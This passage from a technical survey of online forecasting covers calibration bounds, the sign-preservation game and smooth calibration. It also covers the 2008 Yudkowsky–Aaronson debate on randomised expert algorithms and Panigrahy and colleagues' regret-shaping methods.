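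A related method is defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, introduced in 2005. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, begin with its simplest case, where the forecaster only wants the average forecast to match the overall frequency of 1s. Let S be the sum of all past errors, each being the bit y minus the forecast p. After one more round,

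new S² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

The forecaster states 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term is then never positive, whichever bit comes next, and the last term is at most 1. After T rounds, S² is therefore at most T, and |S| is at most √T. In practice, this rule states 0 in the first round and then repeats the previous bit, so |S| never exceeds 1.

On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the rule is wrong in every round after the first, although its average forecast is almost equal to the average outcome. Its calibration error is 99 after 100 rounds, because a 0 follows every forecast of 1 and a 1 follows almost every forecast of 0. To be calibrated, a forecaster has to make its errors cancel separately at each probability it forecasts.

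Vovk and colleagues do this by imagining a gambler who tries to discredit the forecasts. Before each round he names a stake S(p) for every probability p the forecaster might state, and then wins S(p) × (y − p). If he bases S(p) on the past errors of forecasts near p, he profits when those errors persist. The forecaster looks for a p at which the gambler can't win. She can safely state 1 if S(1) ≥ 0, or 0 if S(0) ≤ 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. The forecaster can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval.

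The method is deterministic and works even when the adversary sees the forecast. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the adversary who picks 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise corresponds to a gambler whose stake jumps from positive to negative at one half and is never zero. The forecaster has to randomise against such jumps. Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives the randomised method from the continuous one by smoothing the gambler's stakes.

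### Calibrated forecasts that don't help anyone guess

Calibration is possible on every sequence, including fair coin tosses, so it can't be evidence that a sequence is predictable. Calibrated forecasts may not help anyone guess the next bit even when the sequence is perfectly regular. The table compares three forecasters on 100 rounds of 0, 1, 0, 1, …. It includes the guesses of someone who always picks the likelier bit according to the forecast and tosses a coin when the forecast is 50 per cent.

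| Forecasts | Calibration error | Expected right guesses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every round | 0 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |

The constant forecast of one half is perfectly calibrated and useless for guessing. The third forecaster is miscalibrated, but its forecasts reveal every bit.

The Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and bit, ranks the three forecasters sensibly. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend it for identifying expertise and split it into a squared version of the calibration error and a second part, refinement, which measures how much the bits vary among rounds with the same forecast. The constant forecaster's whole score of 0.25 comes from refinement, because it gives the same forecast before 0s and 1s. The third forecaster always says 0.1 before a 0 and 0.9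 before a 1, so its whole score comes from calibration error. Foster and Hart show how to correct this error during the game by replacing each forecast with the frequency of 1s in earlier rounds that had the same forecast. This soon turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, but it doesn't help a forecaster who always says one half.

One could also require calibration in the odd and even rounds separately. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that the constant forecaster then fails on 0, 1, 0, 1, … but passes on 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …. They cite a theorem that, for any countable list of such checks, some randomised forecaster passes them all on every sequence. The list can include every check that a program can carry out. If a program generates the sequence, one of these checks selects exactly the rounds with a 1, so the forecasts there must approach 1. The forecaster then really predicts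 the sequence, but no program can do this for every such sequence, because the inverting adversary can also be a program.

Other tests with a time limit have the same weakness as calibration. Foster and Vohra describe a result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni, who showed that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes such a test with, say, 95 per cent probability, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with the same probability, whatever the weather does.

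### Why honest forecasts are not always best

Fair coin tosses force a calibration error of order √T. Even if the forecaster says 50 per cent every time, the number of 1s differs from T/2 by about 0.40√T on average. This is also the minimax regret, in mistakes, against the two constant experts. For more than twenty years, nobody could prove that an adversary can force an error of higher order than √T, or that a forecaster can guarantee one of lower order than T^(2/3).

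An adversary cannot force a calibration error of order T^(2/3) simply by dividing the game into T^(1/3) blocks and raising the probability of a 1 from block to block. A forecaster who states the true probabilities does have an error of that order, but one who states the overall average in every round has an error of only order √T.

Forecasters can also offset past errors by misreporting later probabilities. Suppose 100 fair coin tosses come first, then 100 certain 0s and 100 certain 1s. If the tosses give 54 ones, an honest forecaster ends with an error of 4. A dishonest one keeps saying 50 per cent for the first eight of the certain 0s, which makes 54 ones in 108 rounds and an error of zero. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that dishonesty sometimes lowers a forecaster's expected error under any measure that reliably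 gives calibrated forecasts a lower expected error than miscalibrated ones in long games. They also construct measures under which the advantage of dishonesty is exponentially small.

If the calibration error ever reaches B, Qiao and Valiant's adversary can ensure that at least B/2 remains at the end. Either surplus 1s or missing 1s must account for at least half of the error. The adversary can play only 1s from then on in the first case and only 0s in the second. This defeats the forecaster who states the overall average, because that forecaster's error is large midway through the game.

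The other technique, sidestepping, counters cover-ups. The adversary tosses a coin of fixed bias for a whole block and then changes the bias. Suppose a block with probability 1/2 leaves a surplus of 1s on the rounds forecast at 50 per cent. The adversary then uses probability 3/4 for the next block, so forecasting 50 per cent again only increases the surplus.

### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned this contest into a board game played on a row of cells, which stand for probabilities in increasing order. In each round one player, whom later papers call the pointer, chooses an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, marks it with a plus for a surplus of 1s or a minus for a shortage. The new sign removes every plus to its right and every minus to its left, because a block at the new probability lets the forecaster cancel those errors. The pointer plays the adversary's part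 and wants as many signs as possible to survive.

On a board of seven cells, let cell j stand for probability j/8.

| Round | Cell | Sign | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (probability 1/2) | + | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | 6 (probability 3/4) | − | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | 5 (probability 5/8) | + | · · · + + − · |
| 4 | 2 (probability 1/4) | − | · − · · · − · |

For three rounds, the pointer moves right after a plus and left after a minus, halving the available range each time, and no sign is removed. The range is then empty, and choosing cell 2 in round 4 removes both pluses.

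Halving alone preserves only eight signs on 255 cells. Qiao and Valiant improve on this by putting a 255-cell board inside each cell of another 255-cell board. The pointer plays eight rounds in each of eight inner boards, and at least four of the eight signs in each board are the same. In the outer game, this majority sign determines which inner board comes next. At least four signs survive in each of the first seven inner boards and all eight survive in the last, for a total of at least 36 out of 64. Each further level of nesting multiplies the rounds by eight and the surviving signs by at least 4.5, which leads to a calibration error of order at least T^0.528.

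Dagan and colleagues let the pointer reuse emptied cells and show that this version also yields forecasting methods. Each cell now covers a small range of probabilities. The forecaster states the lower end of the range if the sign is a plus and the upper end if it is a minus, so the labeler decides which way the forecast errs. If the pointer could keep a fixed share of n signs after n rounds on n cells, no forecaster could improve on the exponent 2/3. If the labeler can limit the number of remaining signs to order n^(1 − ε) for some positive ε, the forecaster's error is at most of order T^(2/3 − ε/18).

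They found such a labeler. It divides the board into two halves, treats them as separate games, and divides each half again in the same way. A pointer who alternates between halves keeps losing signs, because each move to the right half clears the minuses on the left and each move back clears the pluses on the right, but one who fills the left half first and then stays on the right loses the left half's minuses only once. The labeler responds by favouring minuses on the right to limit the pluses there. This brought the upper exponent below 2/3 for the first time, by an amount they did not calculate. They also raised the lower exponent to 0.54389 using an oblivious adversary, whereas Qiao and Valiant's adversary reacts to the forecasts.

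In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave an upper exponent of about 0.66294. This follows from their simpler labeler, which leaves at most on the order of n^0.00825 × t^0.95746 signs after t rounds on n cells.

| Bound | Exponent | T^exponent for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: fair coin tosses | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Lower: Qiao and Valiant | 0.528 | 1,500 |
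| Lower: Dagan and colleagues | 0.54389 | 1,800 |
| Upper: Dai and Fishelson | 0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Upper: Foster and Vohra | 0.66667 | 10,000 |

The last column omits constant factors, so it compares only growth rates. Even by that measure, the improvement on Foster and Vohra's rate is about 5 per cent after a million rounds, and most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds remains.

Like Dai and Fishelson, Dagan and colleagues first assume that the forecaster knows the true probability of the next bit, then use the minimax theorem to remove that assumption. Their result is again an existence proof. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, which replaces the true probabilities with estimates and adds a correction based on Blackwell's theorem about games with vector payoffs. The algorithm is efficient in theory because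 its running time is polynomial, of order T^(7/2) × log T, but a million rounds would take more than 10^21 steps.

### Smooth calibration

The calibration error treats forecasts of 50 and 50.001 per cent as unrelated. If half the bits are 1s, a constant forecast of one half has an error of zero. Shift each forecast by a different tiny amount, and every round becomes a category of its own, with a total error of about T/2. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, study a measure without this defect:

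smooth calibration error = largest possible sum of f(p) × (y − p) over all rounds.

The function f assigns each forecast a weight between −1 and +1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. Nearby forecasts therefore get nearly equal weights, so their errors can offset each other.

By 2024 researchers knew how to keep the smooth calibration error to at most order √T. Fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of at least order √T, but they don't force a smooth error that large, because small adjustments to the forecasts add little to it. When there have been too many 1s, the forecaster can say 51 per cent instead of 50. Over 10,000 tosses this shifts the sum of errors by 100, twice the typical imbalance of 50. Under the weights f(p) = 1/2 − p, the adjustment adds only 0.01² per round, or 1 in total. Such adjustments can keep the smooth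 calibration error against fair coins down to a power of log T. The best lower bound in 2024 was of order T^(1/3), from an adversary that tosses fair coins until the error is large and then repeats one bit.

Ji and Gu settled the question in November 2026, developing some of the proof ideas with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Their adversary makes adjustments expensive by changing the coin. If S is again the sum of past errors, the next bit is 1 with probability

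1/2 + 3S/(4√T).

For T = 10,000 and S = 20, that is 65 per cent. To bring S down at the same rate as before, the forecaster must predict 66 per cent. Under the weights 1/2 − p, this adds 0.16 × 0.01 to the error per round, 16 times as much as with a fair coin. If the forecaster doesn't bring S back towards zero, S moves like a random walk. Once it is √T/3 above or below zero, the adversary repeats a single bit for the rest of the game so that S can't return. Either way, the expected smooth calibration error is at least 9√T/155, or about 0.06√T. An oblivious adversary can force the same amount of error by simulating the game in advance against the forecaster's average predictions.

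## Does randomising the forecast help? The dispute of 2008

If the best of N experts makes m mistakes, Weighted Majority with β = 1/2 makes at most 2.41(m + log2 N) mistakes. Randomising it lowers the bound to 1.39m + 2 ln N expected mistakes. Blum compares the two versions in the survey *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* and explains that randomising "dilutes the worst case". The improvement still looks odd, because the randomised forecaster sometimes guesses the bit with less total weight.

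In November 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a blog post that the better bound does not show that randomness improves predictions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky had held the general view since at least December 2003, when he wrote in *Re: the virtues of noise*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, that "Noise is not magic". His 2008 post *Worse Than Random* argues that randomness can improve an algorithm only if some step of the algorithm does worse than random. His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations and a program that repeatedly tries 0-0-0-0. Trying random combinations would be better, and trying every combination in order would be better still, because it never repeats a failure. He makes exceptions for intelligent opponents and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take too much computation.

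The next day he turned to a harder case in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), a post with the same title as Littlestone and Warmuth's paper. Exploration can't explain the gain from randomness here, as it does for some algorithms, because the forecaster sees the same bits and updates the weights in the same way whatever it guesses. Bad experts can't explain it either, since both proofs still hold if every expert is right 60 per cent of the time.

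Yudkowsky's explanation is that the worst-case model treats the two forecasters differently. The proof of the 2.41 bound allows for an environment that has access to the exact weights. Such an environment can arrange for barely half the weight to be on the wrong bit whenever the forecaster errs, and for no expert to err whenever the forecaster is right, so the forecaster learns as little as possible. Against the randomised forecaster, the same environment has access to everything except the coin tosses.

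Yudkowsky proposes a test in which a quantum device produces a string of random bits, and the forecaster uses one copy while the adversary gets another. The forecaster's guesses are as random as before, but the adversary can now choose the opposite of each one, so the improved bound fails. He concludes that the bound came from hiding information from the adversary, not from predicting better. He therefore expects the unrandomised version to win "on real-world problems, where the environment is usually not an adversarial telepath", provided that some experts are right more than half the time.

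He also warns that a smaller upper bound does not prove that an algorithm is better, because someone may later prove a tighter bound for the other one. That is true in general, but here no tighter proof can close the gap, so randomising does help in the worst case. With 1,000 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, an adversary can force any deterministic forecaster to make at least 49 mistakes, while the randomised one makes at most 41.5 in expectation. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) found the best randomised rule for this problem and showed that its bound is half the one for binomial weights.

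### Actual and expected mistakes

A commenter called Psy-Kosh objected more simply that the two theorems are not comparable, because the first limits the number of mistakes the forecaster actually makes and the second limits only the expected number. The actual number can be higher, since in the worst case the coins come up wrong every time.

Yudkowsky answered that the two bounds are comparable because the experts' weights follow the same path under both algorithms. Psy-Kosh eventually agreed, but several later commenters did not. A more direct reason is that a deterministic forecaster makes a fixed number of mistakes on a given sequence, so that number is also its expected number of mistakes. Both theorems therefore bound the expected number of mistakes on the worst sequence.

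The two forecasters do differ in risk, as the objection holds, but the difference is small. In the example with 1,000 experts, Weighted Majority never makes more than 72 mistakes. By Littlestone and Warmuth's inequality for unlucky runs, the randomised forecaster has less than a one in a thousand chance of making more than 72.

### Aaronson's reply

Aaronson agreed with part of Yudkowsky's case, that randomness never helps if the probability distribution of the inputs is known. A randomised forecaster could toss all its coins before the game and then follow the resulting deterministic rule. Its expected score is therefore an average of the scores of deterministic forecasters, and at least one of them must do as well as the average.

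Aaronson said that randomness provably can help in the worst case, and he gave an example from outside forecasting. Suppose a string of n bits contains exactly n/4 1s, all in the left half or all in the right. The task is to find out which half contains them by inspecting as few bits as possible. For any deterministic procedure, there is a string on which the first n/4 inspections all show 0. Both answers are then still possible, so the procedure needs at least n/4 + 1 inspections. A procedure that inspects random positions has a 1/4 chance of finding a 1 each time, and the first 1 it finds reveals the correct half. On a string of a million bits, the deterministic procedure may need 250,001 inspections, while the random one needs four on average.

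Another commenter, Don Geddis, accused him of comparing a worst case with an average, since a fixed order of inspection also finds a 1 quickly on an average string. But the random procedure needs four inspections on average for every string, where the average is over its own random choices. The fixed order is fast only on average over strings, so anyone who relies on it has to assume something about where the strings come from.

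Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics, but he suggested replacing the phrase "in the worst case" with a description of a superintelligent adversary who can read all of one's mind except the bits labelled random. Aaronson accepted the description but wrote that computer scientists use the model because "we lack the self-confidence to impose any particular prior on the inputs", not because they believe the environment is hostile. The forecaster can also generate its random bits after the input is fixed, so keeping them from the adversary is not an arbitrary rule.

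By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much a forecaster can be expected to know. Yudkowsky held that once you know your probability distribution, you should optimise for it rather than the worst case. Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once'", because a programmer usually has only a vague idea of what inputs a program will receive.

### Three experts who are right 60 per cent of the time

Yudkowsky predicted that the unrandomised vote would do better, and it does for three equally weighted experts who are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an expert chosen at random.

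The result depends on whether the experts err independently. If F is the share of the weight on the wrong bit, the randomised forecaster errs with probability F. On average, the deterministic forecaster makes F fewer mistakes than the randomised one when the majority is right, and 1 − F more when it is wrong. With three equally weighted experts, following the majority on a split vote therefore saves a third of a mistake on average if the majority is right and adds a third if it is wrong. The table shows how much the pattern of errors affects the result when each expert is right 60 per cent of the time.

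| How the experts err | Majority right | Random expert right |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong together in six rounds out of ten, none in the other four | 40% | 60% |
| Always wrong together | 60% | 60% |
| Independently | 64.8% | 60% |
| All wrong in one round out of ten, exactly one in the other nine | 90% | 60% |

In the first row, each pair of experts is wrong together in two of the six bad rounds, so each expert makes four mistakes in ten rounds. The majority makes six, which is worse than a coin toss, although every expert does better than one. Yudkowsky's condition that some experts beat 50 per cent is therefore not enough for his prediction. The majority also has to be right in enough of the rounds where the experts disagree.

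Even with independent experts, Weighted Majority soon loses its advantage. After 1,000 rounds, two equally good experts typically differ by about 20 mistakes through luck. With β = 1/2, the one with fewer mistakes then has about a million times the weight of the other, and both versions of the algorithm copy that expert, who is right 60 per cent of the time. A commenter who simulated independent experts found that the unrandomised version did better on average, but that nearly all the weight ended up on one expert. He pointed out that if an expert's accuracy p is known and errors are independent, the best vote gives that expert a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). By this rule, an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time has weight 1.39 and outvotes three 60 per cent experts, whose weights of 0.41 add up to 1.22.

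The order reverses against the inverting adversary. With the two constant experts, the weighted vote follows the majority of past bits, so the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … makes it err in all 100 rounds if it guesses 1 on ties. With β = 1/2, the randomised forecaster errs with probability 1/2 when the weights are tied and 2/3 when they are not, for 58.3 expected mistakes. Setting β = 0.9 reduces this to 51.3, while each constant expert makes 50 mistakes.

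Yudkowsky's phrase "adversarial telepath" makes the worst case sound rarer than it is, because an alternating sequence can arise without a telepath. Commenters made the same point about quicksort, a sorting method whose simplest version is slowest on lists that are already in order, which are common in practice. One of them, Peter, argued more generally that the worst input for a short program has a short description ("the worst input for this program"), so simple processes are more likely to produce it than to produce a typical random string.

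### Hedging without coins

A forecaster that can place fractional bets gets the benefit of randomising without having to randomise. If r is the share of the weight on 1, a bet of 2r − 1 earns exactly the randomised forecaster's expected payoff in every round of every sequence.

The deterministic bets therefore have the full guarantee of the randomised algorithm. With Hedge's tuned learning rate, they earn at least the best expert's payoff minus √(2T ln N) in every game, not just on average. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows everything about the forecaster, because the bets use no hidden random bits and the proof covers every sequence. On 100 rounds of 0, 1, 0, 1, …, with β = 1/2, the fractional bets lose 16.7, while deterministic whole guesses lose 100.

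Hedging protects the forecaster. A forecaster hedges when a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bet. A majority vote switches from betting everything on 0 to betting everything on 1 when the weights cross one half, and the adversary exploits that jump. Randomising a whole guess hedges on average. Randomising fails in Yudkowsky's test with the copied string because an adversary who knows the coin flips faces a whole guess again.

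Yudkowsky was therefore right that noise adds nothing to the forecast, since a deterministic bettor does equally well and its score does not depend on random draws. Under some scores it does better. If the penalty is the squared distance from the bit, a forecast of 0.5 is penalised 0.25 per round, while a coin toss between 0 and 1 is penalised 0.5 on average. But this does not make the majority vote better than the randomised one, because only the randomised vote hedges. Hedging does reduce accuracy when the probabilities are known. In Yudkowsky's example of a deck that is 70 per cent blue and 30 per cent red, always guessing blue is right 70 per cent of the time, but guessing blue with probability 0.7 is right only 58 per cent of the time. Aaronson was right that a forecaster who does not know the probabilities may sensibly accept this loss of accuracy in exchange for a guarantee that holds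 on every sequence.

### When the forecaster has to commit

Randomising matters when the forecaster can't split its choice. Blum mentions experts who recommend strategies, which a forecaster can pick between but not average. If some expert is perfect, and the forecaster must guess 0 or 1 but can combine the experts as it likes, the best deterministic rule is at most a factor of two worse than any randomised one. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, study a forecaster that must also commit to a single expert before seeing the question.

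Suppose there are 101 experts and 101 possible questions. Expert i answers 1 to question i and 0 to every other, and one of the experts is always right. If the forecaster chooses expert 7 by a deterministic rule, the adversary can ask question 7 and reveal that the answer is 0. It can do the same with whichever expert the forecaster chooses next, making the forecaster wrong in each of 100 rounds. A forecaster who picks uniformly among all the experts has only a 1 in 101 chance of being wrong on such a question. Once some answer is 1, the perfect expert is known, so the expected total stays below two mistakes. Chase and Mehalel consider any class of experts that a forecaster could learn with a bounded number of mistakes if free to combine them. They prove that randomising keeps the expected number of mistakes over T rounds to order log T, and that for some classes no method has a lower order.

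The gap can be even larger when we count how often the learner consults the experts as well as its mistakes. In *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026), T items have an unknown order, and the learner predicts which lie at or below a hidden cutoff. It can call an oracle that returns a cutoff fitting a given set of labels. If the oracle always returns the lowest such cutoff, then every deterministic learner has some order and hidden cutoff for which its mistakes and oracle calls total at least T − 1. A randomised learner can keep each to O(log T) in expectation.

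But if the oracle returns the middle of the cutoffs that fit, a deterministic learner makes at most log2 T calls, rounded up, and at most as many mistakes. For 1,000 items, that is at most 10 of each. Li concludes that randomisation protects the learner against an oracle that picks unhelpful answers.

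## Reshaping the guarantee, 2010 to 2013

Cover's optimal forecaster for the two constant experts earns |h| − 0.80√T, but his theorem allows many other payoff functions. A function only has to average at most zero over all sequences and change by at most 2 when one bit flips. Between 2010 and 2013, Rina Panigrahy of Microsoft Research and three co-authors looked for functions that might suit a gambler or an investor better. In their papers, they write the bits as +1 and −1 and measure regret in payoff.

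### Almost no loss

A gambler who never bets never loses, but she also misses every trend. Kapralov and Panigrahy show that she can profit from strong trends while risking almost nothing. For any Z below 1/e, their forecaster earns at least

max(|h| − 14√(T ln(1/Z)), 0) − 2Z√T

on every sequence. The last term is the most she can lose. It shrinks in proportion to Z, while the regret grows only with the square root of ln(1/Z).

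The loss can't be exactly zero, because gains on some sequences require losses on others. But sequences with a strong trend are rare, so tiny losses on all the others can offset large gains on them.

If the number of rounds is known, Cover's theorem gives the exact trade-off between R and L. The payoff function max(|h| − R, 0) − L is feasible when L is at least the average of max(|h| − R, 0) over all sequences. The table shows the smallest such L for 10,000 rounds.

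| R | Largest loss, L | Regret, R + L | Sequences with a positive payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 43% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 116.7 | 24% |
| 200 | 1.7 | 201.7 | 4.4% |
| 300 | 0.08 | 300.1 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.001 | 400.0 | 0.006% |

The row for R = 0 describes Cover's forecaster. A forecaster allowed five times as much regret loses at most about a thousandth, rather than 80, but it profits on only six sequences in 100,000.

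Kapralov and Panigrahy prove that this trade-off applies to every method. Suppose a forecaster's regret is at most R, and let q be the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses has a height above 2R. The forecaster earns at least R on those sequences. Its average payoff over all sequences is zero, so it must lose at least qR/(1 − q) on some other sequence. When R is √(T ln(1/Z)), q is at least a fixed power of Z, so their bound is the best possible apart from the constant in the regret.

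That constant matters in short games. To keep the loss to 0.0014 over 10,000 rounds, the theorem allows a regret of about 4,800, so the guarantee is positive only if at least 74 per cent of the bits agree. With Cover's method, 52 per cent is enough. Kapralov and Panigrahy's rule is much easier to run, though. It stores a single number x, which starts at 0 and becomes (1 − 1/T)x + b after each bit b. The size of the next bet is

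Z × erf(|x| / (4√T)) × e^(x²/(16T)), or 1 if this is larger than 1,

and its sign is the sign of x. Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The bet stays close to zero until the lead is several times √T, then climbs steeply.

The proof treats the area under the betting curve between 0 and x as a reserve. If g(x) is the bet, a new bit b changes the reserve by about

g(x) × b − x × g(x)/T + g′(x)/2.

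The term g(x) × b is the payoff, and g′(x)/2 is the loss from fluctuations in x. The shrinkage term x × g(x)/T offsets all but a tiny part of that loss, so the total payoff never falls more than 2Z√T below the reserve, which is never negative.

The shrinkage comes from giving old bits less weight, and the rule needs this discounting. Suppose the bet depends only on the undiscounted height, as it does in Weighted Majority with a fixed β. Let D be the lowest height at which the bet reaches one half. If D ones come and nothing is at stake afterwards, the regret is at least D/2. If the adversary instead alternates between D ones and D zeros, the forecaster makes nearly the same bets on the way up as on the way down and loses at least 1/2 per cycle, or about T/(4D) over T rounds. The product of regret and loss is therefore at least of order T, so a regret near √T means a loss near √T. Kapralov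 and Panigrahy begin by observing that people who have just seen many 0s are inclined to predict another, and they conclude that this instinct has a rational basis in some settings.

The same rule can improve on any existing method. The forecaster starts with a favourite expert, tracks the discounted difference between another expert's payoff and the favourite's, and moves towards the other expert only when that difference becomes large. With N experts, the regret to the best expert is of order √(T ln(N/Z)), and the forecaster ends at most about Z√T behind the favourite. Even-Dar and colleagues had earlier kept the shortfall against a favourite constant, but with a regret of order √T × log T.

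### Regret in every stretch of a partition

If 1,000 ones are followed by 1,000 zeros, the final height is zero, so Cover's forecaster for the constant experts loses about 36, even though the sequence has two obvious long trends. Panigrahy and Popat reward such trends with a payoff function based on cutting the sequence into stretches. A stretch of length x and height h has value |h| − α√x, and the payoff is the largest total value over all ways of cutting the sequence. The forecaster doesn't have to know the best cuts or how many there are.

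They prove that this function is feasible for some α below 10, and their simulations suggest that an α of about 2.1 is enough for games of up to 2,000 rounds. In the example, α = 10 guarantees a payoff of 1,368, and α = 2.1 would guarantee 1,867.

By Cover's theorem, the proof has to show that the function averages at most zero over coin tosses. If the cuts were fixed in advance, α would only have to exceed about 0.80. It has to be larger because the best of the 2^(T − 1) ways to cut a sequence is chosen in hindsight and picks out the lucky runs. Panigrahy and Popat first allow only blocks that come from repeatedly halving the sequence, so the best cutting either leaves a block whole or splits it at its midpoint and treats each half separately. They work up from short blocks to long ones, showing that large values are exponentially rare at every length and that α = 2.8 keeps the average below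 zero. Any stretch of length x can be divided into such blocks, and the square roots of their lengths add up to at most 3.41√x. This gives an α of 2.8 × 3.41, or about 9.6, for unrestricted cuts.

This guarantee covers only the total payoff. A forecaster may fall short in one stretch and make up for it in another, and no method can keep the regret below c√x in every interval of length x. Suppose some method could. Fair coin tosses sometimes give an interval a height above 2c√x, and the forecaster then earns at least c√x. Its average payoff over all intervals is zero, so it must lose on the rest, by an average amount proportional to √x. An adversary can string together k intervals drawn only from the rest, which makes the forecaster's expected loss grow in proportion to k. The guarantee for the combined interval of length kx allows a regret of only c√(kx), which grows like √k, so for large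 k the loss breaks the guarantee. Earlier methods did cover every interval separately, but with a weaker bound of √(x log T).

### Five stocks over 189 trading days

Panigrahy and Popat tested the interval algorithm on minute-by-minute prices of Microsoft, General Electric, Walmart and two exchange-traded funds. Each trading day gave a separate sequence of 389 price changes, for 367,605 predictions over 189 days. They compared the algorithm with buying and holding, Weighted Majority, a version of Kapralov and Panigrahy's algorithm that covers many window lengths, and ARIMA, a standard time-series model that predicts the next value from recent values and recent forecasting errors, with coefficients fitted to the data.

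On average the interval algorithm beat the other two regret-based methods but lost to ARIMA, which has no guarantee for arbitrary sequences. This may be because ARIMA can learn that a fall tends to follow a rise, whereas the interval algorithm benefits only from stretches that move mainly in one direction. The prices were midpoints between the best offers to buy and sell. Traders usually can't deal at the midpoint, so the test measured prediction rather than trading profit.

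A forecaster could combine accuracy with a guarantee by using ARIMA as the favourite expert in Kapralov and Panigrahy's scheme. The scheme would end at most slightly behind ARIMA if the price changes and bets have known limits.

### Discounted payoffs with no fixed end

Andoni and Panigrahy multiply all past payoffs by ρ = 1 − 1/n in every round, so that roughly the last n rounds count and the method works even if the number of rounds isn't known in advance. They discount the height in the same way, so a height of x becomes ρx + b after the bit b. They look for a payoff function f such that whenever the discounted height is x, the discounted payoff is at least f(x).

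Suppose the payoff is exactly f(x) and the forecaster bets B. To meet the target after either bit, it needs

ρf(x) + B ≥ f(ρx + 1) and ρf(x) − B ≥ f(ρx − 1).

Adding the inequalities removes B:

f(x) ≥ [f(ρx + 1) + f(ρx − 1)] / (2ρ).

If f satisfies this condition, half the difference between f(ρx + 1) and f(ρx − 1) is a suitable bet. The step resembles the one in Cover's proof, but the same function f appears on both sides because the target never changes.

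For large n, it helps to measure heights and payoffs in units of √n and write g for the rescaled payoff function. One bit then moves the height by 1/√n, and discounting shrinks it by x/n. In a Taylor expansion of g, the terms of order 1/√n cancel between the two possible bits, and the terms of order 1/n leave

g″ − 2xg′ + 2g ≤ 0.

With an equals sign, this is the Hermite differential equation. Its solutions have only two free constants, whereas a forecaster who knows the end of the game can choose from a vast range of payoff functions. The best bet is the slope g′. If the forecaster treats ones and zeros alike, it is

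c × erfi(x), capped at ±1, where erfi(x) = (2/√π) × the integral of e^(s²) from 0 to x.

The regret is smallest, about 0.92√n, at c ≈ 0.70. With this c, the forecaster bets everything once the discounted height reaches 0.92√n, which is exactly where its guaranteed payoff becomes positive.

Weighted Majority's bet on the same scale is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The table applies both formulas to n = 100.

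| Discounted height | Andoni and Panigrahy's bet | Weighted Majority's bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.91 |

Andoni and Panigrahy, whose graphs use n = 100, report that their algorithm has about 10 per cent less regret than Weighted Majority and, at some heights, a payoff up to 0.3√n higher. Weighted Majority stakes more than their algorithm on small leads and less on large ones.

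The gap is wider for very long windows. An adversary can alternate the bits for a long time, which hurts a forecaster that bets on small leads, and then send a run of ones, which hurts one that raises its bet slowly. A bet of tanh(kx) loses (k/2)√n to the alternation and (ln 2/k)√n to the run, for a total of at least 1.18√n whatever the value of k. The optimal bet loses 0.39√n to the alternation and 0.53√n to the run, or 0.92√n in total.

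With the same discounting, the minimax regret falls to 0.56√n if the forecaster knows when the game will end. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, later solved the undiscounted version, in which the regret has to stay small at every time t. The optimum is 1.31√t in payoff, or 0.65√t mistakes, compared with 0.80√T in payoff when the forecaster knows T. Hedge with a decreasing learning rate guarantees 0.83√t mistakes. Surprisingly, the discounted and undiscounted optima match if we divide each regret by the standard deviation of the corresponding height under fair coin tosses. Both are then 1.31 with an unknown end and 0.80 with a known one.

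The forecaster still has to choose the window length n. In 2010, Kapralov and Panigrahy proposed avoiding this choice by combining their rule over windows of many lengths, starting with the longest. The regret is then of order √(n log(NT)) for every long enough window at once. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, note that the 2010 proof was only a sketch, with gaps and inaccuracies. They prove a similar guarantee for problems in which the forecaster chooses a point in space and suffers a convex loss. *Smoothed Online Convex Optimization Based on Discounted-Normal-Predictor* (2022) had already adapted the rule to problems in which changing a decision is penalized.

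### How far a sequence can drift and stay hard to predict

Financial prices often move further than they would if each step were decided by a coin toss. In *Fractal structures in Adversarial Prediction*, Panigrahy and Popat (2013) ask how far a sequence can drift before a forecaster can exploit it.

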